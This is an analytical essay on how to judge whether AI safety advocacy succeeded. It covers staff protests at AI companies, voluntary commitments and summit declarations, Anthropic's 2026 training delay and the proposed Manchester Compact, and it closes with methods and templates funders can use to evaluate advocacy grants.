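Private protests that fail leave even less of a record. Eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind complained to New York Magazine that leaders listened earnestly, promised changes and then did nothing, according to *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the interviews. An estimate of how often staff protest succeeds should count each of those conversations as an attempt.

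Evaluators can also judge a protest a failure too early. In a 2018 letter, Amazon employees asked the company to stop selling facial recognition software to the police, but it kept selling it. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon suspended police use of the software. The letter probably wasn't enough to cause the suspension, but it may have helped to put a ready-made demand in front of Amazon's executives.

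An evaluator could get a better count with the method Baumgartner and colleagues used for lobbying. This would mean listing every staff letter and major exposé at, say, five companies over five years before looking at the outcomes, then following each one for two years. Until somebody does this, the starting range for company decisions should stay as wide as 5% to 50%. The lack of a full count matters less when a single case has strong evidence of its own. We can be fairly sure that Tencent's employees changed the company's decision without knowing how many other companies ignored their staff.

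### The threat of leaving

Staff can hurt a company by leaving, which gives them leverage that most campaigners lack. The best AI researchers are scarce, and Curi reports that competition for them pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must put safety first and embrace regulation if they want to keep such people.

The clearest example of this leverage is Altman's return to OpenAI. After the board removed him as chief executive in November 2023, more than 730 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days (Allwork.Space, 2023). Fortune (2023) credits this threat with ending the crisis and notes that Microsoft made it credible by guaranteeing a job to anyone who left. Investors also wanted Altman back, so the staff were not the only cause. The episode also shows that employees can use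 their leverage for aims that have little to do with safety, since they helped reinstate a chief executive whom board members said they could no longer trust.

Google's two military disputes suggest when staff pressure is strong. In 2018 thousands of employees objected to a contract reportedly worth well under $20 million, when AI researchers could easily find other jobs. In 2024 far fewer joined sit-ins over a contract worth $1.2 billion to Google and Amazon together, and the industry had recently laid off many workers. Any of these differences could explain why Google gave way in 2018 but not in 2024.

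Employees who resign also give up the threat of withholding their work. When Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 and criticised its safety practices, the colleagues who stayed and publicly endorsed those concerns could still make that threat. Employers have leverage too, because they can dismiss staff. On October 1, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. Some researchers told Axios for *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) that their bargaining power could shrink as AI systems take over more of the work of building new models. If so, evidence from 2018 or 2026 may overstate what staff can achieve a few years from now.

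### Inside work or outside pressure?

Employees can apply pressure as insiders or as outsiders, and often the same people do both. OpenAI's staff used access that only employees have when they questioned Lehane in May. Seven of them also funded a rival super PAC, which added to the political pressure on Brockman's position in a way that any donor could.

An evaluator can find out which part mattered by asking whether the same words would have worked from someone the company could easily replace. If Tencent's managers dropped the quota because employees showed them problems they hadn't foreseen, a junior clerk's post might have worked as well as a star engineer's, and the effort was mostly inside work. If Brockman stopped giving because he feared losing researchers, a clerk's complaint would have changed nothing, and the effort was mostly pressure. Tencent's case looks more like inside work,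 since the company admitted in its notice that its research was inadequate. Brockman's message fits either explanation, because "so much of a distraction" could mean that he had come to see his colleagues' point or that he had seen the consequences of continuing to ignore it.

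## Judging voluntary commitments and summit declarations

Voluntary commitments and summit declarations are often harder to judge than company reversals, because there is no old policy to compare them with. Officials and company staff agree the wording in private and seldom publish the drafts. Each signatory also chooses what to sign, so negotiators tend to remove burdensome terms before the public hears of them. The final text may describe things the companies were already doing.

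In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on technological risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Three weeks later, Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. If he had signed a pledge to that effect, the institute could have claimed a victory even though the pledge would not have changed what OpenAI was doing.

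### Testing for additionality

A commitment is additional to the extent that signatories behave differently because of it. Two comparisons give a rough answer:

1. Compare the promise with what the signatory was doing before it.
2. Compare what the signatory did afterwards with the promise.

If the practice is new and the signatory kept to it, the promise may have made a difference, but the company could also have changed for other reasons.

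At the Seoul summit in May 2024, for example, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. About ten did, counting a draft from xAI. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before Seoul, which leaves about seven. If two of those seven companies would have written one anyway, perhaps because customers were asking, the summit added about five frameworks rather than ten.

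The baseline should be a date before the negotiations began. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul summit, and may have hurried to do so because the summit was coming. An evaluator who used the day before the summit as the baseline would miss any such effect.

A promise can also make an existing practice harder to abandon. That benefit appears only later, when the company has a reason to stop.

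### The public letters and the White House

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a rival explanation for nearly everything governments did about AI in 2023. Leicht writes that policy organisations saw their chance once ChatGPT had won public and political attention. That attention explains why officials were ready to listen much better than it explains what they chose to do.

No leading company paused because of the March letter. It also did not persuade Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in September 2026 that pausing "made little sense back then" because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. The letter's best-documented effect was in Brussels, where 12 members of the European Parliament cited it in April 2023 when they called for a world summit on AI.

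A second public statement, on May 30, declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. This is hard to call outside pressure on the companies, since Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed it. It also came too late to explain why the White House had called in the heads of four AI companies on May 4. The March letter and press coverage of ChatGPT could both have contributed to that meeting. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that month found that 61% of Americans thought AI could threaten civilisation. That level of concern would have made it safer for officials to act, but the poll is not evidence that they acted because of it.

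On July 21, seven companies made voluntary commitments at the White House. Among other things, they promised to let outsiders test new models, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and develop ways to label AI-generated content. For OpenAI, the promise on testing largely fails the first comparison, because the company had already published a report in March on how more than 50 outside experts had tested GPT-4. Several of the promises applied only to models more powerful than any then available.

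This is evidence that insiders shaped the content of the commitments, because company staff knew which practices their employers could accept. It does less to explain why the White House wanted a public promise at all.

The second comparison gives mixed results. Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies that eventually signed, using only what the companies had made public. On average, the companies earned about half of the available points overall, but only 17% of the points for protecting model weights. Companies may have good reasons to keep their security measures secret, so the low score could reflect a lack of disclosure as well as neglect.

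### The executive order and the film

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 went further, because it required developers to tell the government about their largest training runs and share the results of safety tests. The best-documented link to insiders is Politico's report that RAND played a key role in the order. Drafts would show whether RAND proposed the rules or supplied wording for rules that officials had already chosen.

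Another account involves no advocates. Bruce Reed, then Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had found more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film at Camp David whose villain is a rogue AI. The film came out in July, two months after the White House had called in the executives, so it can't have started Biden's interest, and Reed didn't claim that it had. It may have made Biden keener to sign a strong order, but it can't explain why the order set a reporting threshold for training runs.

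Reed added that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard cloned voices. Somebody presumably arranged those demonstrations. If an adviser arranged them to persuade the president, they count as insider influence, and only the film belongs under "neither".

The order's duties lasted less than 15 months, until Donald Trump revoked it. Leicht, writing shortly before the revocation, thought advocates had failed to protect the order from partisan politics. If the order also made Republicans less willing to support later rules, an evaluator should count that against whatever its supporters achieved.

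### The Bletchley summit

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced an AI safety summit. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park that November, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

There is good documentary evidence that national ambition was a cause. On March 13, nine days before the pause letter, the British government announced a taskforce to build the country's own capability in large AI models. In June, Sunak said he wanted Britain to be the home of global AI safety regulation. The letters and polls are not needed to explain why Britain wanted a leading role in AI, but they might help explain why it chose to focus on safety.

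Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on May 24, and Downing Street's note of the meeting listed "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. That was six days before the statement on extinction was published, so the statement can't have put the idea on the government's agenda. The March letter might have, either directly or through the officials who prepared the meeting.

Ian Hogarth is hard to classify as an insider or an outsider. He was an investor applying outside pressure in April, when he warned in a newspaper article against a race to "God-like AI", but he became an insider in June as chair of the taskforce. His appointment shows that the government was comfortable with his views by then, but it doesn't show who brought that about.

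| Outcome | Inside | Outside | Neither | Most useful document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Officials and company staff | March letter, press, polls | ChatGPT's success | OpenAI's March report on testing GPT-4 |
| Executive order, October 2023 | RAND, White House advisers | Press, polls, both letters | A film | Politico's reporting on RAND |
| Bletchley declaration, November 2023 | Sunak's advisers, company heads | March letter, Hogarth's article | National ambition | Downing Street's note of May 24 |
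| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Evaluators, company staff, British officials | Demands for more than a declaration | The hosts' wish for a result | Safety frameworks published before the summit |

None of these documents shows what would have happened without the people it mentions. The Seoul commitments at least have a paper trail from the original idea to the final text.

### Where company safety frameworks came from

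In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level would require. Anthropic credited ARC Evals, a small group that tested AI models and later became METR, with originating the approach. Companies usually like to present ideas as their own, so this credit is fairly strong evidence that the approach came from outside Anthropic.

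The British government then took up the idea. In October 2023, shortly before Bletchley, it published a list of good practices for AI developers, with "responsible capability scaling" first, and asked leading companies to publish their policies. OpenAI released a framework in December, Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, and the Seoul text called for thresholds and safeguards of the same kind from all 16 signatories. California's SB 53 later required large developers to publish a framework.

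There is therefore a strong case that evaluators and company staff shaped the content of these policies. The case for outside pressure is more indirect. ARC Evals had promoted the policies partly as something that both supporters and opponents of a pause could accept. If the March letter made a pause seem possible, executives may have found this milder option more attractive. The letter's organisers would then have contributed to a policy they hadn't asked for. This is plausible, but showing it would require a message from inside a company that compares the two options.

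The frameworks and the other promises have had very different fates:

| Promise | Result | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Let government testers examine models before release (Bletchley) | Met late | In April 2024 Politico reported that most leading developers had not yet done so. By the end of the year, British and American institutes had tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. |
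| Publish a safety framework by February 2025 (Seoul) | Partly met | About ten of the 16 companies did. |
| Be open about the testing of new models (Seoul) | Disputed | Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 weeks before it published a safety report. Sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its word. |
| Apply fixed safeguards to high-risk models (OpenAI, 2023) | Weakened | In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. |
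| Don't train a model without adequate safeguards in place (Anthropic, 2023) | Dropped | Anthropic removed the promise in February 2026. It kept a weaker one, to delay if it was in the lead and thought the risk of catastrophe significant. |

A promise that a company later drops may still have changed the company's behaviour while the promise was in force. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger security and misuse filters, as its 2023 policy required, because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for helping with weapons. A promise can also give critics grounds to object. In the Google case, the parliamentarians whose letter was organised by the protest group PauseAI could accuse the company of breaking a promise only because it had made one.

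### Was Anthropic's training delay additional?

The delay that Amodei announced on November 30, 2026 is much like what Anthropic had promised to do before it dropped that promise in February. According to the announcement, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic had "recently decided" to require a higher standard of alignment and security, so it moved its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January.

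To apply the first comparison, we need to know when the run would otherwise have started. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody would probably blow the whistle on such a public deception. That makes an outright lie somewhat less likely, but it is weaker evidence against a generous description of an ordinary delay. If the run would have slipped by four weeks anyway, the decision added two weeks, a third of the headline figure.

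Anthropic took other steps that are harder to explain as a matter of scheduling. According to Nolan, it had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work in recent months and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders from the teams that build its models.

The six-week figure also overstates the effect on AI progress. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" for a race in which the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but Lifland expects it to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. That is about 5% to 7% of the 42 days, mainly because Anthropic's other research continues while the run waits. If only a third of the delay was additional, and the effect shrinks in proportion, the decision postponed those capabilities by about one day.

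Lifland's higher figure for the 14-day waiting period, a gain of about two weeks, depends on the rule lasting throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress, but Anthropic called the rule an experiment. If it has a 20% chance of lasting that long and otherwise achieves nothing, the expected gain is 0.2 × 14, or 2.8 days, roughly the same as for the training delay.

### Staff, campaigners or Amodei's own judgment

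The publication of the Axios report on staff fears can't have caused the delay. In the article, published on November 24, six days before the announcement, Mills wrote that an Anthropic spokesperson had pointed to delays in pretraining a recent model to allow for more security. This was almost certainly the same delay. The fears themselves, or the reporter's questions, could still have contributed to it.

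The dates also bear on whether the public campaign could have influenced the decision. If the run was delayed by exactly six weeks and moved to January, it was originally due on or after November 20, so the protest on November 19 and the critics' statement a few days earlier could both have come before the decision. But the delay was "at least" six weeks, so the run may have been due earlier in November, and leaders may have decided before either event.

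Amodei's views had changed by September, well before the campaign, partly because of the attack on Hugging Face. This is compatible with his statement that no incident prompted the delay, since an incident in July could have changed his general view without triggering a decision in November.

The denial is also consistent with other causes. Nolan noted weekend rumours that Anthropic had found ways to defeat encryption. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. Such a discovery would be a strong reason to guard a model's weights more closely, even though it is not a safety incident.

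The delay may also have been partly lobbying by example. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, noted that power was about to shift in Washington and that calls for restrictions were growing. Amodei presented Anthropic's voluntary steps as showing that it believed in the principles he wanted Congress to adopt. Ortutay reports that the company's shares still closed up 15.9% that day, although the encryption rumours may have contributed to the rise.

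Staff pressure is especially hard to separate from leaders' judgment because both groups had signed the same text. Amodei and several of his co-founders had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the July staff statement, and we can't tell from the statement whether staff persuaded Amodei or he already agreed with them. Points on which they differed would be more useful. For example, Mills reports that some insiders wanted companies to stop training new models altogether, and Amodei rejected that.

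OpenAI is a partial comparison. Its employees had similar fears, but the November campaign had singled out Anthropic. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. If those requirements turn out to have delayed its models by a similar amount, the campaign looks less necessary as an explanation.

Internal records could settle much of this:

| Main cause | What Anthropic's records should contain |
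|---|---|
| Staff pressure | Objections from people working on the run, followed by a change of plan that leaders had resisted |
| Public campaign | Plans to start on time until mid-November, then discussion of the statement or the protest |
| Leaders' own judgment | A written security and alignment standard from before mid-November, and a start date that moved when the model or its security fell short |
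| Discovery of a dangerous capability | A report of the discovery shortly before leaders tightened the standard |
| Ordinary slippage | Missing chips, data or software, with the safety explanation added later |

Until someone sees such records, leaders' own judgment seems the most likely main cause, because the September essay and the earlier staff moves are both evidence for this. The chance that the November campaign was necessary for the delay is perhaps 10%, near the bottom of the 5% to 50% starting range for company decisions. The campaign is more likely to have affected how prominently Anthropic announced the delay. The estimate for staff pressure should be higher but less certain, since much of that pressure would have reached Amodei as advice from colleagues he already agreed with.

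### The Manchester Compact

On the day of Amodei's announcement, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt a "Manchester Compact" when Britain holds the group's presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims: systems that do what people want and can be corrected, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is a force for good.

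The shared date is weak evidence of coordination. Two people who each picked a working day at random from the same four weeks would match one time in 20. Burnham was also answering questions at a parliamentary committee, which probably fixed the day. But he had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis two days earlier. That call can't have caused Anthropic's delay, because the company's spokesperson had already mentioned it on the 24th. The call could have influenced what Burnham said, or let each man know what the other was planning.

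The inside explanation is the best documented. The Prime Minister's Office traced Burnham's warning about a tipping point to conversations with the heads of AI companies and with the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body. The institute's directors also set out their concerns in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that they warned of "significant limitations" in current safety methods.

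But the copy the government published, AI Security Institute (2026), is dated November 29, the day before Burnham spoke. That is late for a letter to have inspired a named international agreement, a new Cabinet committee and a plan to publish standards. Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter, so its directors may have written it partly to explain a decision ministers had already made. Earlier briefing notes would be better evidence of influence.

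The institute grew out of the taskforce that Britain set up in 2023. Henry de Zoete, one of the two directors who signed the letter, had advised Sunak on AI that year. In 2024, Leicht predicted that governments would give great weight to the advice of such institutes at the next opportunity for policy. If the institute's advice did move Burnham, some of the credit for the Compact belongs to the people who created the institute three years earlier. A comparison of only the months before and after Bletchley would have missed their contribution.

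Several other causes didn't depend on advocates. Hackers had just attacked Britain's work and pensions ministry, apparently with the help of AI, and the G20 presidency was due to pass to Britain anyway. There is less support so far for outside pressure as the explanation. ControlAI had signed up 125 parliamentarians by May, but Burnham's four aims don't include the moratorium on superintelligence that the group favours. The signatures may have made it easier for a prime minister to raise the subject, and Downing Street's files would show whether anyone there mentioned the signatures.

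The Compact can't yet pass or fail the additionality test, because nobody has signed it. Its aims overlap heavily with existing promises. Companies accepted outside testing in 2023, and 15 of the G20's 19 member countries signed the Bletchley declaration, all but Argentina, Mexico, Russia and South Africa. A signature from the United States would mean more now than it did in 2023, because the United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit declaration in February 2025.

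The institute plans to publish details of new standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. An evaluator should record now what each developer discloses, which incidents it reports and which outsiders it allows to carry out checks. Once negotiations begin, companies may start adopting the practices they expect to promise, which would make it harder to tell what the Compact added.

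## How funders judge advocacy when proof is unavailable

A foundation that funds advocacy on something like the Manchester Compact will probably have to renew or end the grant before anyone signs the text, and years before anyone can tell who shaped it. Waiting also does harm, because a group without money loses its staff and contacts, which are most of what the foundation paid for.

The funder has to decide whether giving this group another year of money would achieve more than spending it elsewhere, which is a narrower question than the historian's. Past influence is still useful evidence, because a group that changed one minister's mind is more likely to change another's.

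Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants, and expects them to direct more than $1 billion in 2026. Hazell used to work at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is by far the largest AI safety funder. Grantmakers there can make the second half of a grant conditional on milestones, but somebody has to find milestones that reflect influence as well as activity.

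### Contribution analysis

The evaluator John Mayne devised contribution analysis for programmes that nobody can test with an experiment. Kane, Levine and colleagues, in *Contribution Analysis in Policy Work*, apply his six steps to advocacy:

1. Choose the outcome and ask whose contribution to it is in question.
2. Write down how the work was supposed to produce the outcome, what could have gone wrong and what else could explain the result.
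3. Gather the existing evidence on each link in that chain.
4. Draft an account of the contribution and look for its weak points.
5. Collect more evidence on those points.
6. Revise the account.

Contribution analysis produces a reasoned account of whether and how a group contributed, without expressing that contribution as a percentage. Hopkins (2021) warns in *Tools and tips for implementing contribution analysis* that the method doesn't suit questions about return on investment, which are often what a funder most wants answered.

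The method is also slow. Hopkins draws on five evaluations by the consultancy Itad, each of which took 6 to 18 months and a team of up to nine people. For a small grant, such an evaluation could cost more than the grant. The evaluators never managed to follow the steps in order, and nobody raised a hand when they asked an audience of fellow professionals whether anyone else had.

Problems often start at step one, when a funder asks what influence its work has had and the evaluators examine too many outcomes. By step five, they are short of time and patience, so they test only a few rival explanations, and everyone has grown attached to the first draft. Itad's teams sometimes appoint one member per meeting to challenge the others' biases. Starting with the outcome and working backwards through its causes is a better protection, because the campaign is then included only if the evidence leads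 to it.

### Outcome harvesting and Oxfam's scores

Outcome harvesting, which Ricardo Wilson-Grau and colleagues developed, suits work whose results nobody could specify in advance. The evaluator agrees on the questions with the funder, drafts short descriptions of what changed and how the advocacy group contributed, and corrects them with the group's staff. Independent people who know the events then check a sample. Finally, the evaluator interprets the results and discusses with the funder how to use them. The cost depends mostly on how many descriptions need checking.

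The French Center for AI Safety's four checkable claims amounted to an informal version of outcome harvesting, and the claim about whistleblower questions failed the check. The method's typical weakness is that staff supply the outcomes, so efforts that achieved nothing never appear.

Oxfam's British arm dealt with that problem by choosing projects at random from those that were finished or nearly so. Oxfam GB's *Process Tracing*, a draft protocol from 2013, has eight steps. The evaluator reconstructs the campaign's plan, picks up to three outcomes, documents what the campaign did, and establishes how far each outcome happened. The next steps are to list the rival explanations and test them against the evidence. The evaluator then writes a report and gives each outcome a contribution score:

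| Score | How far the outcome happened, and the campaign's contribution |
|---|---|
| Highest | In full, crucial |
| Second | In part, crucial; or in full, important |
| Third | In part, important |
| Fourth | In part, some; or to a small degree, important |
| Lowest | To any degree, no evidence of a contribution |

Combining how much of a reform happened and how much a group contributed to it in one score hides information that a funder needs. A group that was crucial to half a reform gets the same score as one that was important to a whole reform. The scoring key also has no line for an outcome that happened in full with only some help from the campaign, which is probably a common case. It seems better to report the two judgments separately.

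Oxfam GB's evaluators look for a "signature", evidence that points unmistakably to one cause. Their protocol gives the example of campaign wording that reappears in an official policy. This example gives campaigns too much credit, because copied wording is weak evidence of why officials wanted the policy. Evaluators may also have to skip interviews with a campaign's targets if the questions could harm the campaign. This is sensible for Oxfam, but it can exclude the people best able to explain the decision.

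### Measures along the way

Funders who have to judge a campaign before its outcome is known use interim measures. Tsui, Hearn and Young (2014), in *Monitoring and evaluation of policy influence and advocacy*, recommend that groups at least record what they did, when, with whom, for what purpose and what happened. They also list "bellwether" interviews with influential people who follow many policy issues. An interviewer can ask them what they expect to reach the agenda, without revealing the campaign's issue. If several mention that issue unprompted, it is getting more attention, though the campaign may not be the reason.

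Access is easier to count than a shift in someone's position, but it is weaker evidence of influence, because a friendly official can take ten meetings and change nothing. To measure a shift, a group has to record people's positions before meeting them and, ideally, the positions of similar colleagues it never meets.

### A campaign in Tanzania

One completed evaluation combined contribution analysis with process tracing to find out whether advocates had got nutrition into the party manifestos for Tanzania's 2015 election. The Partnership for Nutrition in Tanzania (PANITA), a network of more than 300 civil society organisations, worked with a cross-party group of about 40 members of parliament to produce a booklet of recommendations, launched in parliament that February. By June the parliamentary group's leaders had discussed it with the ruling party's secretary general and six members of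 its drafting committee.

The evaluators searched the manifestos for 114 nutrition terms. Mentions rose from one in 2010 to 15 in 2015 in the ruling party's manifesto, and fell from five to one or two in the main opposition's. None of the booklet's sentences appeared in either manifesto.

The evaluators tested two rival explanations. The first was that nutrition was already prominent in the manifestos, which they ruled out for the ruling party but not for the opposition. The second was that other groups had done the lobbying. Tanzania had plenty of nutrition organisations, but the evaluators found no other group that had lobbied parliament or the parties on nutrition. Three years later, a senior civil servant on the ruling party's drafting committee told them anonymously that the booklet had come directly from members of the parliamentary group. They couldn't find another drafter to confirm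 this, and the parliamentary records office refused them access.

The evaluators concluded that the campaign had contributed to the ruling party's manifesto, but they could not say the same of the opposition's. That seems right, but they gave too little attention to a third explanation, that the drafters were following their own president. Jakaya Kikwete had declared himself a "nutrition champion" and issued a national call to action in 2013, between the ruling party's two manifestos. The evaluators reply that his successor as candidate, John Magufuli, seemed less interested, but they judged this partly by Magufuli's later record in office. The contrast with the opposition doesn't help separate the campaign's influence from Kikwete's, because PANITA mostly reached ruling-party members and Kikwete led that party, so both explanations predict it.

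The evaluators had also helped with the campaign from the start. This gave them access to papers and conversations that an outsider would not have had, but it also gave them a reason to favor the conclusion they reached. A funder could reasonably renew PANITA's grant on this evidence, but should not tell its board that the manifesto would have ignored nutrition without the campaign.

### The case for trained judgment

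Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt, writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2011, called advocacy evaluation a craft that depends on trained judgment, and thought it almost impossible to evaluate single projects. They compared two large American campaigns, one for health care reform and one for a cap on carbon emissions. Both spent many years building coalitions, winning over businesses and courting the public. Congress passed health care reform in 2010, but the carbon cap never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt thought the difference may have been mainly luck. A funder who looked only at results would have copied the health care campaign's tactics and abandoned the very similar ones used in the carbon campaign.

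Metrics mislead for other reasons too. Tactics stop working once opponents learn to counter them, as happened with mass phone calls to Congress. A small early win can satisfy politicians and exhaust campaigners. Teles and Schmitt would therefore judge an organisation over many years, by how well it notices political changes and adapts to them. They would have funders make varied bets and assess the whole portfolio. Their ideal evaluator, like an intelligence analyst, knows the people involved and how far to trust each of them.

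Suppose each of a skilled funder's grants has a 10% chance of producing a change that would not otherwise have happened, and each of an unskilled funder's has a 2% chance. After ten grants, the skilled funder has a 35% chance of no successes (0.9¹⁰) and the unskilled funder has an 82% chance, so a record without successes proves little. After 50 grants, those chances fall to 0.5% and 36%. This assumes that the grants succeed or fail independently and that somebody can recognise a success. In AI policy, a single election can make dozens of grants fail at once, so 50 grants may provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones.

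In a 2023 conversation, published as Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, Teles described the article as something people could use "to push back against nonsense" from donors, such as counts of downloads and retweets. He compared advocacy to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers, where the target, such as a polluter, survives mostly because nearly every chamber is empty. Advocates need to have a bullet ready, but they don't control when its turn comes. Teles still wants groups to measure things that help them improve, but he worries that these measures become an audit once donors start looking at them. Schmitt wants funders to investigate what they don't know, because so much evaluation only justifies what they already think.

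If funders never count a failed campaign against a group, they protect bad grants as well as good ones, and they can judge the group only by its reputation among funders. Teles and Schmitt themselves warn that friends assess each other too generously. The risk is greater in AI safety, which has 30 to 60 grantmakers, some of whom propose new organisations and recruit the founders before assessing the results. Hazell is confident in the field's grantmaking record but writes that many of the best successes are too sensitive to describe, so outsiders have to take them on trust.

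### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

This disagreement had practical consequences in 2025, when the Center for AI Policy ran out of money and stopped operating. The center had lobbied the US Congress for licensing and independent audits of advanced AI. In two years its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff and ran eight briefings. Three offices accepted its edits to draft bills. This record shows that the center had access and made at least some contribution to the drafts, but not how much it reduced any risk. A former employee later conceded that nobody really knew what difference the center had made.

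Open Philanthropy declined to fund the center because the center's counterfactual impact fell short of an "especially high bar" for lobbying groups. It also doubted the center's political skills and found its lobbying record better than expected but not strong enough. Its letter included no scores or benchmarks. Longview Philanthropy wrote that its donors could not fund all the promising opportunities it had. An adviser at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had supported the center before, admitted to mostly deferring to people in Washington.

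In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, the center's director argues that the field has done most of the abstract research it needs, and that good policy ideas now sit without anyone to promote them. The director blames this partly on funders who mostly employ researchers, and estimates that American AI governance has three researchers for every advocate. There are several objections:

- A ratio of three to one doesn't show where the next dollar would do most good.
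- A bad paper mostly wastes money, but a clumsy campaign can turn one party against AI safety or lock in a poor law. The director answers that advocates can insist on sponsors from both parties. The former employee adds that AI is becoming a political issue with or without advocates.
- The closure may reflect one group's failings. The center hired too fast, and two founding members left early. The former employee gave these mistakes more weight after talking to people who knew the funders.

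The director also wants funders to publish scoring rubrics. One grantmaker objected that if funders scored groups on meetings, groups would hold pointless ones. The director would add points for the quality of meetings and let funders overrule the total if they explain why. The director's confidence in scoring comes from five years of running scored grant competitions for homelessness services. But those services provide beds, which can be counted, and Teles and Schmitt accept metrics for services of that kind. The better part of the proposal is asking funders to write down their reasons, which they can do even when there is nothing to count.

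Others have continued the campaign to move money. A 2026 forum post, *stop donating to ai safety research*, contrasts the AI industry's more than $100 million of federal lobbying in 2025 with $310,000 by the biggest AI safety group that can lobby without limit. Those sums don't show what an additional safety lobbyist would achieve. The post also reported only three policy grants among 158 that Coefficient Giving made in 2025. A commenter listed at least five more, and the author conceded that searching for the word "policy" had been a poor method.

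The post's tax calculation is more useful. A $1 million gift to a deductible charity costs a donor with an income of $5 million about $659,000 after federal tax. Gifts to groups that lobby without limit aren't deductible, so such a group has to do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar to be the better choice.

### What funders publish

Coefficient Giving has published six considerations for AI governance grants: the plan's logic, the applicant's record, strategic judgment, awareness of risks, cost-effectiveness and scale. It weighs them "holistically", so an applicant can't tell which one was decisive. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers score applications from −5 to +5, and the fund at one point required an average of 2.9, but the score alone doesn't show their reasons. Founders Pledge has left groups that lobby without limit out of its AI recommendations. Longview's method is the closest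 to testable, because its grant recommendations include numerical predictions.

Funders also differ in how long they will wait for results. The European AI & Society Fund defends unrestricted grants in *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026*, partly because many of its grantees' victories in 2025 took years of continuous work.

Coefficient Giving has since added political experience by hiring Caleb Watney, co-founder of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, to lead its work on American AI policy. Its announcement, *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), credits the institute with "an incredible track record of counterfactual policy impact". Coefficient Giving was an early supporter of the institute, so this is also praise for its own grant.

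### A template for a grant

Funders can keep the flexibility that Teles and Schmitt want and still say in advance what would change their minds. The example below is a hypothetical two-year, $600,000 grant to a group that wants a state's AI bill to include outside audits.

| Item | What the funder writes before the campaign begins |
|---|---|
| Outcome | The state enacts annual outside audits for frontier developers within two years |
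| Prediction | 30% without the grant, 32% with it |
| Rivals | The sponsor already wanted audits; another state's law supplied the text; an incident; large companies stopped objecting |
| Evidence to seek | Dated drafts from before and after the group's first memo; the sponsor's lawyer's account; the positions of four undecided committee members, recorded before any meeting |
| Credit range if the law passes | 2% to 10% |
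| Renew if | A draft changed after the group's advice and the lawyer confirms why, or two of the four members moved and can explain the group's argument |
| End if | Neither has happened by month 18, even if the bill is about to pass |
| Stop early if | The group's conduct costs the bill its only sponsor from one party |

Suppose a funder predicts that a $600,000 grant to an advocacy group will raise a law's chance of passing from 30% to 32%. If the law passes, the central estimate of the group's share of the credit is (32 − 30) / 32, or about 6%. The expected cost is $600,000 / 0.02, or $30 million per additional law. The funder can compare that cost with those of other grants, and see how much the estimates change if the gain is one point or four.

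The law's passage should hardly affect the decision to renew. The law had a 32% chance of passing if the group is as good as the funder hopes and a 30% chance if the group is useless, a likelihood ratio of only 1.07. The drafts are much better evidence. Suppose a change of the expected kind, confirmed by the lawyer, is 60% likely if the group made the difference and 10% likely if it didn't. Finding such a change would raise the estimated probability that the group made the difference from about 6% to about 29%.

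The group should write its own predictions too, and both it and the funder should leave dated copies with someone else. If the political situation changes, the group can change its plan, provided it records new predictions before the new results come in. The funder can check its forecasts over many grants. If it gave each of 40 outcomes a 30% chance, about 12 should happen. This tests how well the funder predicts political outcomes, but not how well it estimates what each grant added.

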